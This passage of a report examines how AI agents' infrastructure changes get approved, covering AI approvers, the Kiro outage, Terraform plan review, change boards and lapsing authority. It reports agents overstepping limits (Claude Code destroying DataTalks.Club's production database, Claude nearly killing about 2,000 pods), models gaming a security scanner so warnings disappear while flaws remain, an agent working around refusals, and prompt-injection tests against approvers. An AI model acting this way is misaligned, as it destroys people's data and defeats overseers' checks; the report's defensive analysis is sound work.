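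*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Refusing requests may not be enough to restrain the agent either. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

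People may scrutinize a few large approvals more carefully than a stream of small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably matters of taste, but someone who rejects a plan has usually read at least part of it. However, a plan is less specific about what the agent will do, so it is harder to tie the approval to an exact action.

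### The case for an AI approver

Anthropic gave its automatic AI check the same 1,053 dangerous commands that testers had reviewed. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and this rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed, and both missed 110.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, about 100 commands would have got past both. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.09, far lower than between any two leading models. But a second reviewer who doesn't read the requests adds little, even if her errors are independent. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught so few.

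Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but also favours the check. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

An AI approver can also read more than a person has time for. An engineer who gets a request in the middle of the night can't explore the whole codebase and run programs before answering. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems in code, with fewer false alarms, when it could do both.

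Codex now has an Auto-review mode, in which a separate agent answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. The main agent's permissions stay the same. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees.

These checks can catch the mistakes that make bulk jobs dangerous. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods, which are units for running programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

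Designers can make an AI approver more independent by limiting what it reads. Anthropic's approver reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the approver, and a hostile comment on site 612 wouldn't reach the approver directly.

The available test provides little evidence of how much this check helps. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the check could make almost no difference. The difference was larger for Codex, where 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode.

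The check sometimes recognizes a dangerous action but wrongly concludes that the user consented to it, which matters for jobs with unclear authority. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were of this kind. An approver could make the same mistake with "Remove the retired app from all 900 sites" by taking it as permission to delete and rebuild the sites.

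Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. An AI approver can make this more realistic by handling routine requests, so people have only a few to read.

### The Kiro outage

A company can have an approval rule that doesn't apply when it is needed, as in the 13-hour AWS outage of December 2025, in which Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated its environment. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in part of mainland China. A senior AWS employee said engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

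Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it makes it, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). In this case, it had its operator's overly broad permissions and made the change without a second approval.

Amazon disputes the report and blames the misconfigured role, which it calls user error, "not AI". It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the report of a second AWS outage is entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

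If the newspaper is right, second-person approval failed because the rule covered how Kiro usually worked but wasn't enforced in the production system. Kiro could therefore use the engineer's permissions there without waiting for another person. The remedy would be for production to block any such deletion that lacks a valid approval, whatever permissions the caller has. If Amazon is right instead, least privilege failed, and the remedy is to correct the role.

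Besides correcting the role, Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that it also saw a need for a second person. In its statement, Amazon doesn't explain what the reviewer has to approve. If the review covers only the engineer's access, a colleague might reasonably agree that she needs it to fix Cost Explorer, and an agent could still delete the environment. A colleague who saw the proposed deletion would be more likely to stop it, since few engineers would agree to destroy a live system to make a repair.

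In March, after further outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Fortune reported that, according to Amazon, only one of these incidents involved AI, and AI did not cause it. Under the rule, the reviewer probably knows more than the engineer proposing the change. But senior engineers may start approving changes out of habit if agents greatly increase the number of changes to review.

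### Approving a job on 900 sites

The hosting company could ask each of the 18 engineers to approve the removal job for her own 50 sites, since nobody at the company can check the whole job by looking at the sites. Each engineer knows her customers, and she would review one list rather than answer 50 separate requests. If three engineers are away, the agent can still remove the app from the other engineers' 750 sites and wait for approval on the remaining 150.

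Each approval would name the version of the removal playbook and the 50 sites, allow one removal per site, and expire when the night's maintenance ends. If the agent found a modified version of the app, it would have to stop and ask for a new approval. Because the sites may share a database, someone also has to approve the plan as a whole. Many companies give this job to a committee.

An AI approver could then check every removal against these approvals while the work runs. Suppose nine of the 900 removals would damage a site. At the rates in Anthropic's test, an engineer who had already answered 50 requests would probably catch none of the nine, and the automatic check would catch about eight. But those rates come from separate sessions, whereas the nine sites may share an unusual setup. An AI approver that doesn't recognise the problem on one site could easily miss it on all nine, and a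 second AI might too. In that case, stopping the job after the first damaged site would help more than adding another reviewer.

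## Reviewing infrastructure code before it runs

The 18 engineers could approve the removal job with more confidence if they could see what it would change. Many companies get this kind of preview by keeping a written description of their systems and using software to work out how to make the live systems match it. An engineer or agent edits the description, and a colleague reviews the edit before the software changes any live system. In principle, an agent could prepare a change to all 900 sites without access to any of them.

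### From a file to a running system

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in files from which software builds or changes them. One widely used tool for this is Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp. A change made with Terraform usually goes through five steps:

1. An engineer edits the configuration, the file that states what should exist, such as a database with 500 gigabytes of storage.
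2. Terraform reads the state file, its record of what it has already built, and updates that record by querying the live systems.
3. Terraform compares the configuration with the state and computes a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or destroy to make them match.
4. A colleague reviews the edit and the plan in a pull request, a page where people discuss a change before merging it into the shared code.
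5. Terraform applies the plan.

If one line in a shared file puts the retired app on all 900 sites, an agent can propose deleting that line, and the plan will list 900 changes.

The configuration states a result and leaves the steps to Terraform, so a small edit can have drastic effects. In this invented example, an engineer turns on encryption for a database of customer records:

```
-/+ database "customer_records"   (must be replaced)
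      name      = "customer-records"
      size_gb   = 500
    ~ encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

In the pull request, the reviewer sees one changed line that turns on database encryption, which appears to improve security. The plan shows that Terraform would destroy the database and build another, because this cloud service can't encrypt an existing one. The new database would have the right name, size and encryption, but no customer records.

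A careful reviewer who knows what "forces replacement" means will stop this change, but a single replacement is easy to overlook among 900 harmless changes, and the last line of the plan looks balanced, with one database added and one destroyed. The plan also doesn't show how many records the database holds or whether anyone has a usable backup. Some plans even hide the value of the setting that forces the replacement, as in a sample plan from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, where that setting is a secret.

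Reviewers may also read the code without looking at the data it will act on, as happened before Atlassian deleted customers' sites in 2022.

### Rules that a program can check

Terraform can export a plan as structured data, in which a replacement appears as a "delete" action and a "create" action. A company can therefore write a policy check, a program that reads each plan and rejects any that break a rule. The check could reject any plan in which a database's actions include "delete". This would block the encryption change however tired the reviewer was. For the removal job, the company could allow only changes to the app setting on the 900 listed sites. A plan to delete and rebuild the sites would then fail the check.

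An automated check can't determine whether the company wants a deletion. A rule that blocks database deletions to protect customer records also stops an engineer from retiring an obsolete database, so someone must be able to grant exceptions. The same rule will miss a plan that keeps the database but cuts backup retention to zero. A check also can't use facts missing from the plan, such as whether last night's backup works.

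A change can also satisfy a rule without serving the rule's purpose. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three older models Terraform files with a security problem that a scanner had found, and asked for a minimal repair. They tested the 288 repairs in stages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the main model, 83.3% of the repairs removed the scanner's warning, but only 39.6% produced a valid plan. Some of the original files couldn't produce a plan in the test environment either, so the models weren't responsible for all of that drop.

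More worryingly, human judges found that 71.4% of the apparently successful repairs to real-world files removed the warning but left the security problem in place. This figure covers only files whose plans could be compared with the originals, and the rate was at least 57.1% for each of the three models. In nine cases, the scanner had flagged an access policy that covered every resource instead of naming specific ones. The models rearranged the policy so that the scanner no longer detected it, but access remained unrestricted.

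The 71.4% comes from only 14 repairs, and the prompt didn't explain the purpose of the check. Current models might well do better. But agents often retry until the checks pass, which rewards any change that gets past the rule, so whoever reviews the plan has to ask what the rule was for.

### The plan reviewed and the plan run

The plan in a pull request is often only a preview. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* explains that Terraform computes another plan after the merge, and the new plan may differ because someone merged another change first or altered a live system by hand. An engineer could approve 900 harmless changes on Monday, and Terraform could run them on Tuesday along with a database replacement caused by a colleague's edit. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to review the final plan too.

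Saving that plan to a file closes most of the gap, because Terraform then performs only the changes in the file. Terraform also checks that the file is current, as a reply under *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum explains. Each version of the state has a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same across versions. The saved plan includes both, and Terraform refuses to apply it if either differs from the latest state. Someone then has to make and review a new plan.

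The company still has to make sure that Terraform runs the file the reviewer read. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform takes a saved plan as approval and applies it without prompting for confirmation. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends letting only one plan await approval at a time, so that nobody applies the wrong one. A company could also tie the approval to the file's digest, as Jing did with scripts.

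A saved plan doesn't protect against every later change. If an engineer alters a server by hand after the review, Terraform doesn't record a new version of the state, so the serial number still matches. Companies can scan for such differences between the record and the live system, known as drift, but the scans produce many alerts. In *Demo: tfdrift*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) sorted changes into four risk levels and tested the method on more than 150 Terraform workspaces. Filtering by risk removed 73% of the alerts but also hid 6% of the changes that mattered for security.

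Agents working at the same time cause a related problem, because Terraform tracks only the changes made within its own workflow. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to remove a virtual machine permanently while another tries to destroy and rebuild it. If the rebuilding agent acts first, the removing agent's request fails, and it keeps retrying until it destroys the new machine. If the removing agent acts first, the other agent finds the machine gone and builds a new one. The error messages don't reveal the conflict in either case. Terraform can lock a state file so that two runs can't use it at once, but this doesn't help if the agents use different state files.

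### How an agent destroyed a course platform

In February 2026 an agent used Terraform to destroy the live systems of DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform and teaches Terraform, published his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He describes the following events:

1. Grigorev wanted to move a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate.
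2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing systems, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform files from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to them.
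4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then decided that it would be "cleaner and simpler" to delete the duplicates through Terraform, and ran the command that destroys everything in the state file.

The deletion removed the network, the servers, the automated backups and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS support found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

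Fortune attributed the loss of the course platform to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicate resources but not the deletion, because Terraform could not have destroyed the platform without a record of it. After the agent restored that record, a command that would have removed only the duplicates applied to everything. The command itself had not changed, so someone who reviewed only the command would have missed the difference.

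A Terraform plan would have shown the database deletion, because it lists every resource Terraform is about to destroy. In his timeline, Grigorev mentions automatic approval, which skips Terraform's confirmation prompt. HashiCorp advises using this option only where infrastructure isn't critical. A policy check against deleting databases would also have helped, but only if the agent couldn't bypass it. The agent was working on Grigorev's computer with access to his live systems, so it could have run Terraform without the check.

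Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores a backup to confirm that it works. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His experience supports this, since few people would have thought to forbid an agent from unpacking an old state file.

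### How well people and models write this code

People make many mistakes in infrastructure code even without AI agents. In *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) read 6,612 code changes from 285 open-source projects and found that 3,364 related to defects. They sorted these into eight types, then used an automatic classifier on a larger set of projects, including 94 from an online commerce company and a bank. Errors in configuration data, such as a wrong setting or value, were consistently the most common type. A policy check that catches forbidden values may still accept a permitted value that is wrong for the system.

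Language models did poorly in early tests. Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-InfraBench*, asked 20 models to make 100 edits to realistic infrastructure code. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% in a single attempt. That model dates from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current agents, which can also run tests and correct their mistakes. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) found that error messages helped Claude 3.5 correct its Terraform files, raising the share with valid syntax from 79.7% on the first attempt to 100% within seven. But valid syntax is a low standard, since the edit that would destroy the customer records also has it.

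In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) compared infrastructure code written by newer models with code written by people. Shaw gave 100 tasks to 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and ran three security scanners on the results and on 634 files written by people. Smaller files tend to have more warnings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Every model configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and 1.4 for files with 20 or more, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference was therefore largest in short files, which reviewers are likely to give the least attention.

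The tasks explain part of the gap, because 52 of the 100 explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. When Shaw left those out, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. But a warning isn't necessarily a real vulnerability, and most of the generated files would have failed basic validation before they reached a live system.

Code that developers submit looks better. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 GitHub pull requests, separating agents that worked openly from those whose involvement showed only in traces within the code history. By May 2026, agents accounted for about 23% of monthly infrastructure pull requests.

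| | People | Agents identified from traces | Openly identified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Merged | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Merge rate compared with people in the same project | – | 4.0 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
| Broadens permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| May destroy stored data | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The size difference is the clearest problem for reviewers, who have about four times as many lines to read. The last two rows are less certain. The differences in permissions could be due to chance, and Barrak and colleagues call the figures on destroyed data tentative because they had very few confirmed examples to test their classifier on. The type of change may be a better guide to risk. About 24% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure broadened permissions, and roughly a quarter of their migrations and removals might have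 destroyed stored data.

Barrak and colleagues also paired 2,645 pull requests by agents with pull requests by people from the same projects, and looked for six wasteful or fragile patterns. At least one appeared in 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the people's. The most common was failing to keep the state file in shared storage, which was also Grigorev's mistake. These findings are compatible with Shaw's because Shaw counted security warnings in models' first attempts, whereas Barrak and colleagues counted different faults in code that someone had chosen to submit.

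### How well people and models review it

Merge rates are a poor measure of how carefully people review. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only 2.8% to 6.4% of the AI agents' pull requests that were closed without merging. Most of the rest were closed without a stated reason or because another change had replaced them.

Security experts may not agree on what needs attention. Shaw asked three practitioners to rate a sample of the tasks, and their agreement on whether a task tested security was barely better than chance. An AI judge matched the experts' consensus on whether details were invented 94.4% of the time, but gave the same score as the experts for the soundness of a design only 27.8% of the time. Such a judge could reasonably check whether a setting exists, but shouldn't decide whether the overall design is safe.

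*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested two older models as reviewers on 430 real scripts, 341 of which had known security weaknesses. When asked only to analyse the code for security, GPT-4o found 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 51%. With step-by-step instructions, both found at least 67%. Newer models probably find more, but a model that reviews another model's code may miss the same weaknesses the other model missed.

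None of these studies measured how often reviewers notice that a plan would destroy a database. The case for reviewing plans therefore rests mostly on what a plan makes visible, and companies can't assume that reviewers will catch everything it shows.

### Does an agent that only proposes changes need live access?

Infrastructure code seems to solve the problem of agents having more access than any one person. The agent edits files, people approve the plan, and an automated pipeline tests and applies the merged code. The agent would then need permission to propose code, but no permissions on live systems.

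Reviewing infrastructure code before it runs works well for planned changes to things the files describe. If a shared file installs a retired app on 900 sites, the agent can delete the relevant line and let the pipeline compute the plan. The agent needs to see that plan to correct its mistakes, but the pipeline can show it the plan without giving it the credentials.

Even permission to propose code can give an agent some access. HashiCorp warns that if a pipeline passes secrets to Terraform while it computes a preview, anyone who can submit a pull request can discover them. A hostile instruction in a file could therefore lead an agent to propose code that exposes a password before anyone reviews the code. Previews should run with read-only credentials and only those secrets the proposer is allowed to see.

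Reviewing code before it runs doesn't work for diagnosis. An agent asked why site 612 is slow needs to look at logs, traffic and perhaps the database's current workload, none of which is in the configuration. Read-only access might be enough, but it can still expose customers' data. If the agent has to try a fix to test its diagnosis, it also needs a way to make changes, and waiting for a review of each attempt could make a short investigation take days.

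Data repair is a poor fit too. The configuration can specify that a database exists and how large it is, but it doesn't normally contain the customers' records. If a bug has added the wrong tax to 40,000 invoices, editing the configuration won't correct them, so someone has to run a program on the data.

The same is true of many one-off bulk jobs. Suppose customers installed the retired app themselves, through their own settings pages. The app isn't in the company's files, so there is no line to delete and Terraform has no difference to compute. Engineers can now use a Terraform feature called actions to define a one-off operation in code and run it on request. A company could use an action to start a removal program, and review that program like any other code. But the reviewer would be reading a script and might not get a list of its effects on each site. She would need a trial run or a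 separate report to get the preview that makes Terraform plans useful.

An agent that only proposes code can do part of the work without access to live systems. For the rest, the company needs restricted tools or temporary permissions. It should not give the agent broad access just because some jobs can't be done by editing infrastructure code.

### The pipeline as the most privileged account

Moving the permissions out of the agent puts them in the pipeline, which needs all of R to remove the app from 900 sites. It often needs much more, because it builds and changes everything the files describe. If the files also define roles and permissions, the pipeline can grant new access, including to itself.

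Companies have good reasons to concentrate access this way. HashiCorp says that as a team grows, giving each engineer the keys and certificates needed to run Terraform becomes a burden and a security risk. With a shared pipeline, engineers no longer need them. But anyone who can merge code can then use the pipeline's permissions indirectly. An agent with no direct access to any of the 900 sites would in effect control them all if it could merge its own code.

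The pipeline could also become a confused deputy, because it applies merged code with its own permissions regardless of who wrote it. Permission to merge therefore has to be as tightly restricted as permission to change the sites directly. An agent that proposes code must not be able to approve it, or to change the policy checks or the pipeline's settings, since an agent whose plan fails a check might try to change the check so that the plan passes. Changes to the checks or settings should need approval from people who don't depend on the plan going through.

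The company can also limit the pipeline's access at any moment. It can use one account with read-only access to compute plans, and give another account permission to make changes only after someone has approved a saved plan. HashiCorp cautions that Terraform can't tell whether two sets of credentials lead to the same cloud account, so the company has to check this itself. It also has to protect the saved plans, which can contain secrets in readable form, even those that Terraform hides on screen. The agent should therefore see the displayed output and not the file.

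Splitting the pipeline would limit the damage further. The hosting company could run 18 pipelines, each with its own state file and permissions for 50 sites. A thief who stole one pipeline's credentials would reach only those 50, and each engineer could approve the plan for the sites she knows. But if all 18 automatically use the latest version of one shared file, a bad edit could still reach every site. The company should therefore set each pipeline to use a specific version, so it can try a new one on 50 sites before moving the other 850.

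## Change advisory boards and pre-approved changes

Each of the 18 engineers could approve the plan for her own 50 sites without knowing that another team intends to replace the shared database that night. Many companies rely on a change advisory board to catch such conflicts. The board reviews proposed changes to live systems and advises whether they should go ahead. It can't discuss every change, so companies let routine ones skip review if they follow a well-known procedure that has worked many times. An agent, however, may do routine work without following a fixed procedure.

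### Three classes of change

Change advisory boards come from ITIL (originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a set of guidance on running IT services that the British government began in the 1980s. ITIL sorts changes into three classes.

| Class | Who agrees to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the procedure once, in advance | Replacing a failing router with an identical one |
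| Normal | Someone assesses each change, more thoroughly if the risk is higher | Switching to another data centre |
| Emergency | Staff act as soon as possible, under a faster process | Repairing a fault that has taken customers' sites offline |

The first two examples come from Atlassian, which sells software for managing changes. The guidance has become less rigid over time, and BMC, another software company, sees this in ITIL 4's renaming of "change management" to "change enablement". According to *Change Enablement*, a guide to ITIL 4 from the university Metro State, a designated "change authority" decides on normal changes. ITIL 4 encourages companies to spread this authority out, for example through peer review or automated testing, and the board may advise on high-impact changes. Many companies still require their boards to approve every change.

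### What a board can see

A code reviewer looks at one change and the systems it touches. She could see from the plan for the removal job what would happen to each site, but not that the database team is working the same night, that the support desk has only two people on duty, or that a retailer's sale starts in the morning. A board with members from those teams could move the job to the following week, or leave the retailer's site until after the sale.

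A change advisory board can also weigh risks that aren't technical. If a retired app has a security flaw, waiting a week exposes customers to attack, while hurrying might disrupt their business. An engineer can estimate both risks but may not have the authority to choose between them, because that is a business decision.

Clashes between teams are a serious source of risk. Financial firms in a British study agreed that the main risk factor in high-risk projects was dependence on other projects, according to *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

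Boards are much worse at finding technical faults. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people so far removed from a change might not understand its implications. A board would have had little chance of spotting the query bug that sent Google's machines to have their disks erased.

### What the surveys found

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google Cloud survey programme that studies how organisations build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested the claim that formal approval makes changes safer. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. The report found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower failure rate.

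The survey data also supported the explanation that extra approvals slow teams down, so teams save up their work and release it in larger batches. A large batch affects more of the system at once and is more likely to fail. If managers respond to the failure by adding another approval, the batches grow again. A clear process seems to help, since respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

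The report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals, but a large sample can't show whether boards cause poor performance or result from it. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with their releases, so some of the low performers may have boards because they were already performing badly. "Performance" also includes speed, so any approval that takes time will lower it to some extent, whether or not it prevents failures. The finding on failure rates avoids this problem, but it relies on respondents' reports about their own organisations, and failing to find a benefit doesn't show that there is none.

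One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavy approval in earlier research as "negatively correlated" with failure rates. Taken literally, this would mean that heavy approval was associated with fewer failures. It is probably a slip, because the next paragraph describes the earlier research as consistent with finding no such benefit.

### What the British regulator found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, had records of actual changes to work with. For its 2021 study, *Implementing Technology Change*, it analysed about a million changes that firms had made to live systems in 2019, and added questionnaires and workshops. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that 1.6% of changes led to an incident, which came to 13,767 incidents, 14% of them affecting customers. (Since 13,767 is 1.6% of about 860,000, the rate may not cover every change in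 the sample.)

Bad changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Changes that firms called "major" were about twice as likely as others to cause an incident.

Firms often relied on boards to check these major changes. The boards approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and at some firms the board had not rejected a single change. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes this as a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". Most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, which Osborne Clarke put down partly to respondents overrating themselves.

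The high approval rate is consistent with effective review. If about 1.6% of all changes cause an incident and major ones are twice as risky, roughly 3% of major changes cause one. A board that rejected exactly those changes would still approve about 97%. Judging a real board requires knowing whether the changes it rejected were the dangerous ones, which the published summaries don't include. A board that has never rejected anything is harder to defend, although engineers may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting because they expect a review.

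The study also can't show what would have happened without boards. Firms decided for themselves which changes were major, and boards reviewed the riskiest ones, so we would expect a high incident rate among those changes. A comparison with emergency changes, which often skip the usual checks, doesn't help much. Simmons & Simmons report that emergency changes were less likely to fail, and that the FCA could only guess why. One suggestion was that staff might not have logged a second incident when one was already open. However, Osborne Clarke, summarising the same study, associate emergency changes with lower success rates.

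### The case for keeping boards

The FCA suggested that boards might act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. An air traffic controller rarely forbids a flight but often changes when it leaves. If a board moves the removal job to avoid the database work, the records will show an approval, even though the board prevented an outage. Rejection rates don't measure this scheduling, which is the part of a board's work that code review can't replace.

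Some evidence suggests that good governance helps. In the FCA's study, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. *The New Change Management*, an article by the research firm Forrester, reports a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability. Neither result proves that boards prevent outages, because well-run companies probably do many other things well too. Forrester also found no correlation between sending every change to a board, which a significant share of companies still did, and either availability or the rate of failed changes.

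Large firms make too many changes for a board to review each one. The firms in the FCA's study made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, or about 670 a week, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. A board that met for two hours a week would have about 11 seconds for each change.

Critics and defenders of boards therefore disagree less than they seem to. DORA wants colleagues and automated tests to check individual changes, while boards coordinate teams, improve the process and settle conflicts between speed and business risk. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), another law firm's summary of the FCA's study, recommends better use of boards, more thorough risk reviews and automatic approval of smaller operational changes. On either view, a board should probably discuss the removal from 900 sites once, as a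 whole, rather than site by site.

### Can an agent's job be a standard change?

If the company regularly removes retired apps, it will want to stop asking the board for approval each time. According to Metro State's *Change Management*, a standard change needs a defined trigger, tasks that are "well known, documented and proven", authority given in advance and, usually, low risk. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the manual for a widely used change-tracking product, adds that the change should be frequent and its steps repeatable. A change that meets these criteria doesn't need approval from a colleague or the board.

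The removal job has a clear trigger, since the company knows when it has retired an app. The other conditions depend on how the agent works. An agent that calls a fixed playbook for each site follows documented steps, but one given only the instruction "remove the retired app" may use different methods from site to site. Fifty successes by that agent could cover several procedures, each tried only a few times.

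Fixed steps are arguably only a means of keeping the risk predictable, so a company might instead pre-approve a result and some limits. For example, the agent could use any method that leaves the site's data intact and that an engineer can reverse within an hour. This could suit work that varies from site to site, and a program could enforce some of the limits. But the company would still need evidence that the agent succeeds often enough, which takes more runs than one might expect.

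Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that a removal goes wrong no more often than the average change in the FCA's study, which was 1.6% of the time. If the true failure rate were 1.6%, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be

0.984^n

This falls below 5% when n reaches 186. A job that runs once a week would need more than three and a half years to build that record. Counting each site as a separate run would build it faster, but the calculation assumes independent runs, and runs on similar sites are not independent.

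An agent could also combine pre-approved changes into a larger change that nobody has approved. Atlassian's examples of standard changes include creating a new instance of a database. Suppose the company has also pre-approved pointing a site at a different database and deleting databases that no site uses. An agent could do all three in turn and replace a customer's records with an empty database, without needing approval for any step. A person could do this too, but would probably recognise that the three steps together were a migration. The company could prevent this by requiring a new assessment whenever an agent combines standard changes on the same resource.

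The safest arrangement is to pre-approve the playbook as a standard change, rather than the agent's job. The agent may investigate with read-only access and call the playbook where it fits. Someone has to assess anything else as a normal change. This is less flexible, but the record of success then belongs to a procedure that stays the same.

### Authority that lapses with its evidence

Even a good track record only describes an agent's past behavior. A company that approved an agent in January may be running a different model by June under the same approval. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it, so that the authority shrinks when the evidence no longer applies.

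The proposal separates two questions about each piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is still a sound record, and applicable if the conditions in which someone gathered it still hold. A test of last year's model can be perfectly valid and have no bearing on this year's. Only evidence that passes both tests can support a claim about the agent, such as "it removes apps reliably". A policy then determines how much authority the supported claims justify:

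effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

The ceiling is the most the company has decided to let the agent do, and the agent's effective authority can't exceed it. Good evidence can restore or increase that authority up to the ceiling, but only a separate decision by people can raise the ceiling.

A model update would reopen the approval of the removal job. Suppose the board has approved unattended removals by an agent running on model M1, based on 186 clean runs. Without such evidence, the board's policy allows the agent to propose removals but requires an engineer to approve each one.

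1. The AI company replaces M1 with M2, and the hosting company's systems record the new version.
2. A map of dependencies shows that the 186 runs are evidence about M1.
3. The runs remain a valid record but no longer apply to the agent, so the claim that it removes apps reliably loses its support.
4. The policy reduces the agent's authority to making proposals. A counter that tracks changes in authority, which Shajari calls an epoch, goes from 41 to 42.
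5. A removal that the system authorised under epoch 41 is still waiting in a queue. When it reaches the gateway to the sites, the gateway compares the numbers and refuses it.
6. The company tests M2. If the results meet the standard the board has set, the agent regains its authority under epoch 43.

The board only has to meet again if it wants to change the ceiling or the policy. The playbook's own record also remains valid, because its fixed steps never depended on M1, and an engineer can still run it by hand.

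An approval can lapse even when the agent hasn't changed. In one of Shajari's tests, a trading agent had permission to place orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated trades. It regained its original authority when the market returned to those conditions. For the removal agent, the equivalent might be a kind of site that no earlier run covered.

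In other tests, changing the model reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colours had no effect. After the same loss of evidence, a cautious policy ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. In a further test, the gateway refused an order from an earlier epoch before it reached the broker.

These tests show that the logic works as designed in one prototype with a simulated broker, but not that it prevents harm. The system reacts only to changes it can observe in dependencies that someone has written down. If an AI company updated a model without telling its customers, the old approval would stay in force. The gateway also can't stop an action if authority changes just after its final check, unless the system that carries out the action takes part in the check. Shajari proposes a second counter, which the prototype doesn't include,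 for cases where one approval lapses but the agent's general authority does not, such as when a single customer withdraws consent.

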